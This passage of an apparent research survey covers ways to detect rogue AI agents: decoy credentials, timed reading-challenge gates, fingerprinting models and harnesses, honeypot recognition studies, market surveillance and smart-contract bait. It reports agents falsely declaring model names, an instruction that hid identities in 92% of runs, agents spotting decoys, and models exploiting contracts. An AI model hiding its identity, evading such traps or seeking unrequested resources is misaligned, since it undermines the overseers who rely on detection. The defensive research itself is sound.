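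### What silence shows

InferD recorded no agent sessions, but that is weak evidence about how common agents are. Hammouchi and Lenzini conclude that the result mainly reflects their deployment. They point out that they had not put the planted credentials where thieves look for them, and that agents may rarely reach a single server in eight weeks. An agent could also have recognised the decoy and left.

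The same reasoning applies to the proposed gauge. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 10% chance that rogue agents are active, and that if they are, the bait has a 20% chance of catching at least one within a year. If nothing else can set off the alarm, a year without an alarm lowers the defender's estimate only from 10% to about 8% (0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9)). If the bait had a 95% chance of catching one, a year without an alarm would lower the estimate to about 0.6%.

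Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. A defender could get a rough idea by giving test agents goals that require computing power, letting them search a closed copy of the internet, and counting how many find and take the bait. The result would apply only to agents like those tested. It would be hardest to interpret the subtlest traps catching nothing, because the agents they are meant for are also the most likely to recognise them.

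The author concedes that a superintelligent agent would probably see through every trap, but argues that less capable agents are likely to come first if AI improves gradually. These agents could do harm themselves, and catching one would give people time to prepare for the next. This is a reasonable case for building the traps. An alarm could be informative, but the lack of one wouldn't show that there are no dangerous agents. If a very capable agent appeared without weaker ones before it, the traps might never catch anything.

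A rising gauge could mislead people too. Attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). A gauge that counted every contact with a decoy AI service might have shown a similar jump, though thieves and resellers could account for most of it. A better gauge would count only requests where the agent's instructions and history show it seeking resources its operator never asked it to obtain. Neither Symantec nor Amazon has reported such a request.

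## Traps that pay out only for a task few clients can do

People, scripts and AI agents often go after the same things, so it is hard to find bait that only an agent would take. A defender can instead offer an ordinary reward behind a gate, which is a step that a client must complete to get the reward. If few clients other than agents can complete the step, completing it is evidence that the client is an agent.

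### Why a gate must be both varied and quick

A test that singles out agents has to be too varied for a script and too fast for an unaided person. Suppose a decoy server releases a list of passwords only to clients that pass a test. A script could easily do a thousand multiplications in 20 seconds, so that test would stop only people. Asking the client to read a customer's letter and name the faulty product, with no time limit, would stop most scripts but not people. Asking it to do this for ten different letters in 20 seconds would stop people and most scripts, while an agent could probably handle all ten in one call to its model.

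| Gate | Script | Unaided person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand multiplications in 20 seconds | Passes | Fails | Passes by running a short program |
| One letter, no time limit | Usually fails | Passes | Passes |
| Ten different letters in 20 seconds | Usually fails | Fails | Usually passes |

Varying the task keeps out scripts and the time limit keeps out people, so how much each matters depends on who visits. Variety alone may be enough on a honeypot that receives almost nothing but scripts, but a shop's website, which people also visit, would need both.

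Intrusion investigators look for the same combination of adaptation and speed in their logs. A gate's designer has an advantage over them in knowing exactly what the client had to read and when it arrived.

### A reading challenge made from invented facts

Xu and Li built a gate of this kind for services that want to admit agents and keep out scripts. They call the evidence it provides Proof-of-Agentness. The client receives a long report full of invented facts and has to answer a question about it. The process has five steps:

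1. In advance, the service uses a language model to write a private library. It contains names, possible values, report templates with blanks, and questions. Each question comes with a small function that computes its answer.
2. For each challenge, the service uses a secret random number to choose a template, names and values. The chosen names and values make up a small invented world.
3. The service fills in the blanks to produce the report and the question.
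4. It applies the question's function to the invented world and stores the answer.
5. The client receives only the report and the question. The service compares the client's answer with the stored one.

The service doesn't need a model to check the answers, because it had the facts before it produced the report. Making a challenge and checking the answer took about a third of a millisecond in total.

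One challenge is a 624-word report on laboratory tests of six items, including the receptors GABA-A and CXCR4. The question is "Between GABA-A and CXCR4, which had a higher IC50?" IC50 is the concentration of a substance that halves some biological activity, but the client only has to find the two values, 0.14 and 8.35, and answer "CXCR4". The report also contains dozens of other numbers, as well as an early claim that the two receptors looked interchangeable and a later retraction of that claim.

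Xu and Li gave the same 100 challenges to eight models and two scripts. One script, Nearest Text, chooses the answer that appears closest to the question's keywords. The other, Shallow Relation, uses fixed patterns to extract names, properties and values, then looks up or compares them.

| Client | Correct answers | Median time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models together | 96.5% (772 of 800) | 1.4 to 6.1 seconds, depending on the model |
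| Weakest model, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 85% | 1.4 seconds |
| Nearest Text | 21% | 0.003 seconds |
| Shallow Relation | 4% | 0.002 seconds |

Besides making reading mistakes, the models failed some questions because their answers had the wrong format, and a safety filter stopped Claude Haiku 5.5 from answering two questions about food safety. A formatting error or a safety filter could also make a legitimate agent fail the gate.

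### How much a pass proves

One correct answer is weak evidence that a client is an agent. The models answer correctly 96.5% of the time, and Nearest Text, the better of the two scripts, does so 21% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. If such scripts outnumber agents 100 to 1, a client that passes has only about a 4% chance of being an agent. A wrong answer is more informative, because the script is about 23 times as likely as the models to give one (79% against 3.5%).

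A service can get stronger evidence by requiring three correct answers in a row. If the answers are independent, a model gets all three right about 90% of the time (0.965³) and Nearest Text about 0.9% of the time (0.21³), for a likelihood ratio of about 97. With 100 scripts for every agent, a client that passes is about as likely to be an agent as a script. But the service turns away about one agent in ten, or about four in ten if the agents use MiniMax-M3.1-Flash.

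The answers may not be independent, because some kinds of question are easier for a script than others. In the test, 60 questions asked for a value, 20 compared two items, and 20 asked which item had the highest or lowest value. A script that picked one of the two items at random would get half of the comparisons right, so it would pass three in a row one time in eight.

The service must also limit how often a client can try. Nearest Text should get three answers right in a row about once in 108 attempts. At three milliseconds per answer, that would take about a second of computing, so unlimited attempts would make the gate almost useless.

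A script written for this challenge would probably do much better than either of those tested. In the receptor example, each value follows the term "IC50" in the same sentence as the receptor's name, so a short program could extract both and compare them. Xu and Li's library has only 40 report templates. If the service chose among them at random, a client would see all 40 after about 170 challenges on average. The client's developer could then use a model once to write extraction rules for every template, and the resulting script could pass without one.

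Xu and Li recommend keeping the library private, replacing it from time to time, and discarding any challenge that a simple script can solve. Discarding those challenges would stop the scripts used for screening but not necessarily a better one. The 21% scored by one general-purpose script is therefore not an upper limit for scripts.

### Whether people could pass, and what a time limit would add

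The twelve people in Xu and Li's study did the shopping tasks but not the reading challenge, so the study doesn't show how often people would pass the challenge or how long they would take.

People could probably answer most of the questions if they had time. The typical report has about 820 words, which takes nearly three and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, but someone who searched the page for "IC50" might need less than 30 seconds.

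Xu and Li set no time limit because they wanted to exclude scripts, not people. If people also visit, a defender who wants to single out agents would need one. Suppose half the non-agents are scripts that pass three challenges 0.9% of the time, and the other half are people who pass 90% of the time. The overall false-positive rate is then about 45%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 97 to about 2. If a time limit reduced the people's pass rate to 1% without affecting agents, the ratio would rise to about 93.

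It may be hard to choose a time limit that doesn't affect agents. Qwen3.8-Flash answered every question correctly, but its median time was 6.1 seconds, so a six-second limit would reject about half of its answers. The researchers sent the challenges directly to the models, whereas an agent's harness would need extra time to fetch the report and submit the answer. A limit of 15 seconds might work, but the defender would have to time both agents and people to find out.

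A time limit wouldn't help much against a person with a chatbot. Pasting the report into a chat window might take too long, but a browser extension could send it to a model automatically. The limit wouldn't help against scripts either, since they answer in milliseconds and can add a delay to look like a model.

### Amazon's decoy as an accidental gate

AWS's decoy MCP server resembled an ability gate. A client took fake cloud credentials there within 348 milliseconds and then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. AWS had "moderate confidence" that the client was an autonomous agent, based on both the variety and the speed of its actions. According to Computertrends, AWS reasoned that a fixed script could have acted as fast but couldn't have called unknown tools, while a person would have been far slower and would probably have made a typing error.

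Other details are better evidence of automation than of a model. The client tested the credentials within ten seconds and soon opened a second connection over SSH. It set up scheduled tasks to keep its access and listed storage areas and user accounts. About a quarter of its actions came less than half a second after the previous one. But it averaged only one action every eight seconds over the whole session, which a person with prepared commands might match.

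AWS's claims about people and scripts are estimates, and the press accounts mention no test of either on the same decoy for comparison, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio. Infobae reports that AWS's decoy network records nearly two billion interactions a day, so even a very unusual script will probably turn up sometimes.

Since a script could find the right tool by searching for a keyword, a stronger gate would require the client to work something out before receiving the credentials. For example, the tool might require a site code that the client could get only by combining remarks in two other tools' descriptions. If the remarks and the code changed for every visitor, no one could prepare a script from a single visit.

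### *Say Shibboleth*: gates before a staged reward

The way a client completes a gate can also reveal something about the client. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) uses gates to identify the model and harness behind an attack. The title comes from a story in the Book of Judges, in which soldiers recognised their enemies by how they pronounced the word "shibboleth".

One of the traps is an MCP server that appears to hold credentials for electrical substations. To obtain them, a client must do the following:

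1. It names the model it is using, which the server requires before opening a session.
2. It requests the credentials for a particular site.
3. It writes an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback note (a plan for undoing a change), each in response to a separate request.
4. It receives the fake credentials once the server has accepted the last text.

These steps look like a company's normal procedure for changing a system. The attacker has a reason to complete them, so the trap doesn't depend on an injected instruction.

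### Discriminative power

Pasquini and colleagues define the discriminative power of a gate as the average difference between what two attackers supply to it. Each attacker has a configuration, which is a particular model in a particular harness. For a gate g,

δ(g) = the average of TV(g(c), g(c′)) over pairs of different configurations c and c′

Here g(c) is the distribution of inputs that configuration c supplies. TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. When there are only two possible inputs, it is the absolute difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to one of those inputs.

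Suppose a gate asks for a note and the defender checks only whether the note begins with a ticket number. 80% of configuration A's notes do and 30% of configuration B's do, so the distance is 0.5. If A and B are equally common, the best rule is to guess A when the number is there and B when it isn't. This is right for 80% of A's notes and 70% of B's, or 75% overall.

If a third configuration, C, also begins with a number 80% of the time, the distances are 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0 between A and C. The gate's discriminative power is the average of these distances, about 0.33. The average doesn't show that the gate can't distinguish A from C.

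Discriminative power is also less useful than the likelihood ratio for finding rare agents. If agents pass one gate 80% of the time and scripts pass it 30% of the time, the distance between the probabilities is 0.5 and their ratio is only 2.7. If the probabilities at a second gate are 50.1% and 0.1%, the distance is the same but the ratio is 501. The two gates have the same discriminative power, but a defender looking for one agent among a thousand scripts would do far better with the second.

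The researchers estimated discriminative power from simulated attacks. Claude Opus 5 designed a trap, agents attacked it, and a judge model tried to tell their records apart. The researchers then had the attackers interviewed about whether they had suspected a trap, and used the replies to revise the design.

### Identifying 15 models

The traps provide evidence about the model through the name the client declares and the way it writes. The declared name is often false at first. In 32% of runs, the agent gave at least one false name, usually that of a retired model. Claude Sonnet 5 gave six false names in one run before giving its own.

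The server therefore refuses placeholders and names that agents commonly borrow, and the defender accepts the first plausible name that remains. This rule identified the right model in 89% of runs, whereas accepting the first name given would have been right in 76%.

To compare writing, the researchers broke each text into sequences of two to five characters and gave more weight to the less common ones. They averaged the results for each run and compared them with stored examples from 15 models. The table shows how often each method identified the right model. The second trap uses A2A, a protocol for communication between agents.

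| Trap | Declared name | Writing | Name first, then writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| A2A change desk | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | Not tested | Not tested |

The overall accuracy of about 90% therefore depends mostly on the agents naming themselves. The writing is still useful evidence, since random guessing would be right only about 7% of the time.

Combined accuracy hardly changed when the researchers left one harness or one kind of task out of the training data, which is a stricter test than the random splits in many studies of website visitors. But it stayed high because it relied partly on declared names, which need no training. On the MCP trap, accuracy from writing alone fell from 45% to 36% when the kind of task was not in the training data.

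Pasquini and colleagues have also run their traps on the internet at a small scale. They report real attack attempts, including one attributed to DeepSeek V4.1 in DeepSeek Harness. They had stored no examples of that model's writing, so they presumably identified it from what the client declared.

### Identifying four harnesses

A harness affects an attack in ways the model may not control. To measure this, Pasquini and colleagues built a trap that looks like a system for updating a fleet of computers, with three fake credentials in its log. Some harnesses hide part of a secret before passing text to the model, and they differ in which secrets they detect.

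| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password in a web address | Shown | Partly hidden | Shown | Shown |
| Two-part token | Partly hidden | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Three-part token | Partly hidden | Partly hidden | Shown | Shown |

Every harness shows the model at least one complete credential, so the attack can continue. If the client returns a shortened credential, the way it was shortened identifies the harness. If the client returns a complete one, the defender can rule out any harness that would have hidden it.

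Two more tests narrow the choice. The server delays its answer to one request by 150 seconds, which shows when the harness times out or lets the model continue. It also records whether several checks arrive together or one after another, because some harnesses run a model's tool calls in parallel.

These rules identified the right harness in 92% of runs. In just under half of the runs, they relied on a clear difference in behaviour and were always correct. In the rest, they relied on weaker signs that the model could also have produced. For example, a model may choose to make one call at a time. The rules identified Claude Code with 96% accuracy, but it ran only with Claude Opus 5, so this figure may partly reflect the model rather than the harness.

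### When agents hide their names

An attacker can defeat the request for a name with one sentence in the agent's instructions. Pasquini and colleagues told six models never to reveal their identity and to give a particular false name instead. The agents did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method's accuracy fell just as far because it accepts a plausible name before checking the writing.

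The writing classifier's score fell only slightly, from 81% to 77%. Both figures are higher than the 54% in the main test of the same trap, but this test was easier because it used only six models and one kind of task, and the classifier had already trained on examples of all of them.

The researchers propose accepting a declared name only if they have stored examples of that model's writing. This raised combined accuracy from 8% to 79% for agents that lied. But all three false names in the test belonged to models for which they had no examples, so an attacker who chose the name of a well-known model in the collection would get past this check. The defender could compare the name with the writing, but the classifier makes so many mistakes that a mismatch wouldn't prove a lie.

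### Telling agents from people is a different test

*Say Shibboleth* tests whether a defender can tell agents from one another, not whether it can tell them from people or scripts. Every attack in the study came from an agent, so the 90% and 92% figures don't measure how often the traps would mistake a person for an agent. The writing classifier always chooses the most similar model, so it would assign a person's note to a model too. A person or a script could also declare any model's name.

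The traps might still help with that question if the defender also recorded how quickly the client wrote. In a published record from an early version of the MCP trap, Kimi K3 wrote about 280 words in 36 seconds in response to a series of requests, several times faster than most people can type. The texts, which included a notice to a control room and an explanation of checks before an update, also suited the requests.

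But that version always requested the same texts in the same order, so a script's author could have prepared the texts after one visit. A gate meant to exclude scripts would need requests that varied as much as the reports in the reading challenge. To measure how well the gate worked, researchers would have to give the same requests to people, people with chatbots, scripts and agents.

### After the gate, a script can take over

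Passing a gate is evidence about the client only at that moment. The client may stop using a model immediately afterwards. For example, an agent could solve a reading challenge and then start a script that sends a thousand requests. Xu and Li found that a challenge used 1,647 tokens on average, which would be less than two tokens per request in this example.

Something similar happened in the Kimi K3 record. After obtaining the credentials for one substation, the agent requested those for another. It resent its earlier texts with only the site's name changed, which a script could have done, and the trap accepted them.

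A service can reduce this problem by making each pass expire quickly and cover only one client and a few actions. But legitimate agents then face more frequent challenges and spend more time and tokens on them. Xu and Li acknowledge this trade-off and leave the right balance to future tests.

A thief's agent or a person consulting a chatbot can also complete the task, so the service needs separate evidence to decide what the client may do.

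### Agents that recognise the trap

A capable agent may realise that the reward is fake and decline to do the task. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI attackers recognise decoys. They used 16 web applications, each with decoy versions and real versions with and without a security flaw. The attackers included Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. They were told that the target might be a honeypot and that they could report it and leave.

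The attackers identified decoys in 24% of runs on average when a language model produced the decoy's replies, and far more often when the decoy followed simple fixed rules. As evidence, they commonly cited replies that contradicted earlier ones, and sometimes slow responses.

The attackers also mistook some real applications for honeypots. Gemini CLI recognised many decoys, but it made this mistake at a similarly high rate. Such an attacker would avoid some traps but also give up on some real targets. With the same instructions, the attackers successfully attacked between 59% and 99% of the real applications that had a flaw, which confirms that they were capable.

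Agents find more decoys when they are told to look for them. The 24% figure might therefore be lower for an attacker that hadn't been warned, and higher for one with detailed advice.

The trap's design also affects whether attackers recognise it and whether it obtains the information it seeks. When Vero and colleagues told the decoy's model to try prompt injections, the attackers recognised the decoy in 50% of runs instead of 24%. Pasquini and colleagues compared their own gate with an injection. The gate obtained the agent's true model name in 14 of 15 runs, while the injection obtained it in none of 30. Every agent whose messages they analysed recognised the injection as an attack of that kind, but none treated the gate's request for a name as hostile during the attack.

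If some agents recognise a trap and leave, the defender detects fewer agents, but a pass is still strong evidence that a client is an agent rather than a script. Suppose 24% of agents leave before starting the three reading challenges. The share of all agents that pass falls from 90% to 68%, and the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 97 to about 74. Not passing becomes much weaker evidence that a client is a script, because it goes from being about ten times as likely for a script as for an agent to about three times as likely.

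These numbers apply only if the agents leave before they reach the gate. In *Honeyval*, attackers sent the model-run decoys an average of 78.5 requests per run, so many could have completed an early gate before becoming suspicious. An agent that leaves after passing has already given the defender the evidence, so the defender has a reason to put the gate near the start, as long as the task still looks like one a real service would require.

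## Detecting AI agents in markets

Automation is normal and lawful in markets, whereas on a website it can be a warning sign. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, notes that professional trading without computer algorithms is now an exception. Evidence that rules out a person therefore does little to identify an AI agent, because the observer must still tell the agent apart from the many ordinary trading programs.

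An observer also has less information in a market than on a website. A website can inspect a visitor's browser and record pointer movements, but an order contains little more than an instrument, a price, a quantity, a time and a sender. The same order for 100 shares at €20 could come from a person, a fixed rule or an AI model that had just processed the morning's news.

*SoK* (2026), a review of security in commerce between agents, distinguishes autonomous financial agents, rule-following trading bots, and "co-pilot systems", which need a person's confirmation. Market records rarely show which of the three produced an order.

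### What supervisors of exchanges hold

Supervisors of regulated exchanges have much better records than the public does. MiFID II is the EU's main set of rules for financial markets. One of its technical standards, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017), requires exchanges to record when a trader places, changes or cancels an order, and when the order trades. Investment firms report completed transactions by the end of the next working day. Firms and exchanges keep the order records for five years and supply them to supervisors on request, according to the European Commission.

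A supervisor can use these records to calculate a trader's message rate (how many instructions it sends per second) and its cancellation rate (the share of its orders that it withdraws). A high message rate rules out a person typing each order and is evidence against a model choosing each one. A program that sends 500 orders a second has two milliseconds for each, far less than a large language model needs to write a reply. An agent could still have chosen the program's settings beforehand. One order every few minutes could come from a person, a script or an agent.

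A high cancellation rate may lead a supervisor to look for manipulation, but it doesn't show what kind of program sent the orders either. Market makers, which continuously offer both to buy and to sell, cancel and replace their offers whenever prices move.

### What an algorithm identifier marks

Two fields in the EU's order records look more promising. One identifies the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision, and the other identifies the person or algorithm responsible for executing the order. Both fields record a person by national identification number and an algorithm by a code of up to 50 characters. The fields are meant to provide accountability. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), which covers transaction reports, explains that a person or algorithm that makes investment decisions may be responsible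 for market abuse.

The code marks an algorithm but doesn't show whether that algorithm contains a language model. ESMA defines an algorithm as a computerised set of instructions or rules that autonomously determines at least one parameter of an order, such as its price or timing. Both an agent and a ten-line script that buys whenever a price falls by 2% meet that definition.

| How the order came about | Investment decision field | Execution field |
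|---|---|---|
| A trader at the firm takes a chatbot's advice and enters the order by hand | The trader's number | The trader's number |
| The firm's fixed-rule program chooses and places the order | The program's code | The program's code |
| The firm's AI agent chooses, and an ordinary program places the order | The agent's code | The program's code |
| A broker's customer uses an agent, and the broker's program places the order | Blank | The program's code |

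In the first case a model was involved, but only a person appears in the record. ESMA doesn't count the use of software as algorithmic trading if the software only informs a trader and the execution isn't algorithmic.

The last case may become the most common for private individuals' agents. The two fields cover only people and algorithms within the exchange's member firm, so the customer's agent doesn't appear in either. A separate field identifies the customer, which helps to determine who operates the client but not whether a model is involved.

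The record also doesn't show when people and algorithms execute an order together, because the firm names only the one it considers primarily responsible.

A supervisor can still ask a firm how its algorithm works. ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor its main standard for algorithmic trading firms specifically addresses AI, but it recommends that firms and national supervisors recognise the use of AI. It suggests that supervisors check how firms take AI into account in their annual self-assessments, and it expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. Supervisors would therefore depend on firms to document their models accurately, and ESMA's guidance isn't binding.

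A further field could record whether an algorithm calls a language model while it trades. Like a signed web request, it would help only when operators are honest. No such change seems close. In its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025), ESMA decided not to propose amendments to the standards that contain the identifiers, because it wanted a wider review of reporting burdens first.

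### Do models have a recognisable trading style?

Without a reliable label, a supervisor would have to recognise an agent from its orders. No published study appears to have tested a method for telling AI agents from other trading programs by their orders, whether on an exchange, a prediction market or a blockchain. ESMA's guidance on AI doesn't include such a method either. Studies of how models trade suggest that a general signature would be hard to find.

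Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, had language models trade in a type of laboratory market where people are known to produce bubbles and crashes, even though traders are told the asset's fundamental value. The models generally priced the asset near that value, and their strategies varied less than people's do. These differences might help to tell models from people, but a simple script that buys below the fundamental value and sells above it would also keep prices close to it.

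The pattern doesn't hold for every model either. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found almost no mispricing in markets run by DeepSeek V3 and severe bubbles in those run by Llama 3.1 70B. A detector trained on one of these models might miss the other.

Even a single model's trading activity can change with the wording of the news. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families and changed only how they presented a company announcement. When the text explained the company's layoffs, the Mistral agents traded at 74.7% of their opportunities, up from 14.0%. Their share of the orders in that trading round rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. If a detector used Mistral's trading rate from one version of the announcement, that rate would be wrong for the other.

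*AlphaForgeBench* (2026) had six models write trading strategies and concluded that each model has a characteristic "trading frequency fingerprint". This is hard to accept, because all six models produced strategies with a median of 100 to 200 trades over five years, and the paper itself calls the distributions "strikingly similar". The models also wrote the strategies as code beforehand, so scripts made the trades, not agents.

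Data for a proper test may already exist. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts that users funded with real cryptocurrency in early 2026. In each account, an agent running on the model Qwen3-235B traded for up to 21 days. Because the researchers know that agents ran these accounts, they could compare the agents' trades with those of people and rule-based programs trading the same tokens at the same time. They would then need to test the detector on other models and harnesses, because it might learn only the habits of this platform, as some website detectors learned only the traces of browser-automation software.

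### Wallets that trade around the clock

Prediction markets and blockchains publish far more data than exchanges do, but they don't require anyone to identify an algorithm. On Polymarket, people trade shares that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A public blockchain records each trade under a wallet, an account identified by an address. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one. A blockchain can treat transactions by agents and people identically, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes as a possible advantage for agents.

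Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) tested all 2.3 million wallets that traded on Polymarket between September 2025 and August 2026. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, counted a wallet as machine-run if it met two conditions in the same month:

1. It placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day.
2. Its median gap between orders was under 60 seconds.

The 12,685 wallets that met both conditions were about 0.5% of the total, but they made 63% of the trades and accounted for 28% of the money traded. Bitquery timed orders rather than completed trades, because a large order can keep filling in small pieces while its owner sleeps. Timing completed trades would have raised the count to 17,329 wallets.

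The conditions are strict but don't quite rule out people. A wallet needs an order in every hour of one day, so two or three people sharing it could meet them. Bitquery acknowledges that some of these wallets may belong to teams.

Other definitions give very different results. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports a Bloomberg analysis that attributed 75% of trading volume to bots that made up 5% of wallets. A simple count of trades would be a poor substitute for either method. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) found that 11% of a sample of nearly 12,000 active accounts made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks, but a keen person could reach that threshold with about 24 trades a day.

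Passing Bitquery's test is evidence of automation, but Bitquery doesn't claim that it shows who wrote the software. The test may also miss many AI agents. The 3,505 Qwen accounts made 7.5 million calls to the model over 21 days, or about one per account every 14 minutes. An agent that placed one order per call at that pace on Polymarket would fail the 60-second condition, so Bitquery would count it as an ordinary trader.

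Whether the test misses agents that trade slowly matters most in slower markets. Machine-run wallets accounted for 55% of the money in markets within 15 minutes of settling, but only 16% in those with more than a week to go. An agent that reads the news might do well in a market that takes weeks to settle. The 16% figure could mean that few agents trade in these markets, or that they trade too slowly for the test to count them.

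Another method measures how regular a client's timing is. The coefficient of variation is

CV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

The coefficient of variation (CV) of the time between trades is 0 for a wallet that trades exactly every ten minutes, and high for one that alternates between short bursts and long silences. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026) describes a study that applied this measure to posts on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Regular posting suggested that an agent was running on a schedule, and irregular posting suggested that a person was prompting the agent. But the study only compared two ways of running an agent. A script on a timer would also have a CV near 0, so *Manufactured Authenticity* treats regular timing only as "automation-consistent behavior".

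### Grouping wallets

Investigators can also look for groups of wallets that trade often with each other and seldom with anyone else. Researchers at Columbia University searched for such groups on Polymarket and flagged 14% of 1.26 million wallets as showing signs of wash trading, in which traders buy from themselves or their partners to create false activity, according to Fortune (2025). Such a group is evidence that the wallets share an operator or are cooperating, but not that an AI model controls them, since a short script can pass shares back and forth.

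Similar trades are weaker evidence of a shared operator, because traders copy one another. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia, 2026) describes investors who find historically profitable wallets on the public record and repeat their trades. ChainCatcher notes that some tools do this automatically for people who can't program, so estimates of bot trading include money that people have routed through bots. If an agent bought shares after reading a court ruling and 40 other wallets copied the trade within seconds, grouping wallets by similar trades would flag all 41 as suspected agents, 40 of them wrongly.

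Research on insider trading shows why a suspicious trading pattern may not be enough to classify an account. One method flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before an event, traded mainly on that event and stopped afterwards. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) explains that the same pattern could come from newcomers drawn by a major event, accounts set up to collect promotional rewards, or legitimate traders who use a new account each time for privacy. The method's false-positive rate is unknown. A list of suspected agents based on trading patterns would also have an unknown false-positive rate until someone checked it against accounts whose operators were known.

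In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2026) call for research on extending existing fraud-detection systems to cover harmful behaviour by agents. They point out that anyone can create several addresses and use services that obscure where money came from. Investigators may still identify an operator when the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities, but this wouldn't show how the operator chose the trades.

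### A cryptocurrency reward behind a flaw

A defender could place a reward on a blockchain behind a gate to avoid having to interpret trades. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out by its own rules. Its code is often public, so a client that finds a mistake may be able to take the money.

The trap could work as follows:

1. The defender writes a contract that resembles an ordinary one, puts $2,000 in it and plants an unusual flaw that standard scanning tools don't detect.
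2. A client reads the code and works out how to exploit the flaw.
3. The client tests the attack on a private copy of the blockchain.
4. It sends a transaction that carries out the attack on the real contract.
5. The defender records the time, the receiving address and the method.

This bait has to contain real money, unlike a fake password, because anyone can check a contract's balance. The defender loses that money each time someone takes it.

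Agents have been able to do this kind of work since at least 2025. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in research that Anthropic supported, tested ten models on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together the models produced working attacks on 207 of them. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of the 20 contracts exploited after June 1, 2025, which its training data should not have covered.

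The researchers then tried 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, using simulated blockchains so that nobody lost money. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. These were the costs for GPT-5:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| One run on one contract | $1.22 |
| All 2,849 contracts | $3,476 |
| Each flawed contract found | $1,738 |
| Average revenue per attack | $1,847 |
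| Average profit per attack | $109 |

The profit was small, but Xiao and colleagues regard the cost as a rough upper bound because they did little to select promising contracts. Newer Claude models also needed far fewer tokens per successful attack than older ones, so scanning has probably become cheaper since.

At an hour per contract, a person would need more than a year of full-time work to read all 2,849, whereas an agent's operator pays $1.22 for each. A modest reward hidden among thousands of ordinary contracts might therefore attract agents much more than human experts. It would still have to be large enough to pass the operator's filter. Xiao and colleagues, for example, considered only tokens with at least $1,000 available for trading.

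### Who claimed the reward?

A claim on the money in a bait contract is weak evidence of an agent, as the events around the two new flaws show. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money exposed by the first flaw, an anonymous outsider recovered it and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. Either outsider could have been a skilled person, a person working with a model, or an agent. If the contracts had been bait, the defender would have seen two claims and had no way to tell which kind of actor made them.

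The address that collects the money may not even belong to whoever found the flaw. On many blockchains, transactions wait in a public queue before they take effect, and some trading programs search this queue for profitable transactions to copy:

1. The solver sends a transaction that exploits the flaw.
2. A copying program finds it in the queue, substitutes its own address for the solver's and simulates the result.
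3. If the simulation shows a profit, the program sends its copy with a higher fee.
4. The copy takes effect first and collects the reward, and the solver's transaction fails.

The copying program doesn't need to understand the flaw, so a script can collect a reward that only a capable solver could have earned. If agents solved 40 of 100 such contracts and people solved the other 60, and copying programs overtook half of the solvers in each group, a defender who labelled every collecting address as an agent would be right only 20 times.

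Recording the queue would help, because the earliest version of the transaction probably came from the solver. But solvers can avoid the queue by sending a transaction privately to whoever assembles the next block. The defender could also make the attack depend on a number calculated from the sender's address, so that a simple copy sent from another address would fail. This would filter out many copying programs, but the solver could still be a human expert.

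### Traps for trading programs

Salmonella, a trap from 2021, targeted sandwich traders, which are programs that watch the queue of pending trades for a large purchase, buy first to push up the price, and sell immediately afterwards. Salmonella was a token that looked ordinary, and its owner placed a tempting purchase of it in the queue. The programs bought the token to profit from that purchase, but they lost money because the token's contract delivered only 10% of the amount when anyone except the owner made a transfer, while its log recorded the full amount.

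Salmonella selects for nearly the opposite of what an ability gate does, because it catches programs that follow a fixed rule without examining the token's code. Falling for it is therefore evidence of an ordinary trading program. An agent that read the code might notice the special treatment of the owner, but an agent that had launched a sandwich-trading script would lose money like anyone else. Avoiding the trap proves little, since most people and programs never trade the token.

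A defender could combine the two ideas by making the reward difficult to copy and spreading it over many contracts, each with a different flaw. Dozens of claims by one operator within an hour of the contracts' release would be much better evidence of an AI agent than a single claim, for the same reason that a gate works best when it is both varied and quick. But the operator might use a new address for each claim, and the defender would then have to link the addresses first.

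No one appears to have tested whether such a reward can detect agents. A test would need to offer the same contracts to agents, expert auditors, auditors working with a model, and conventional scanning tools, with copying programs active on the network. Xiao and colleagues tested only agents, so their study shows that an agent could claim the reward, but not how much more likely an agent is to claim it than a person or another kind of program.
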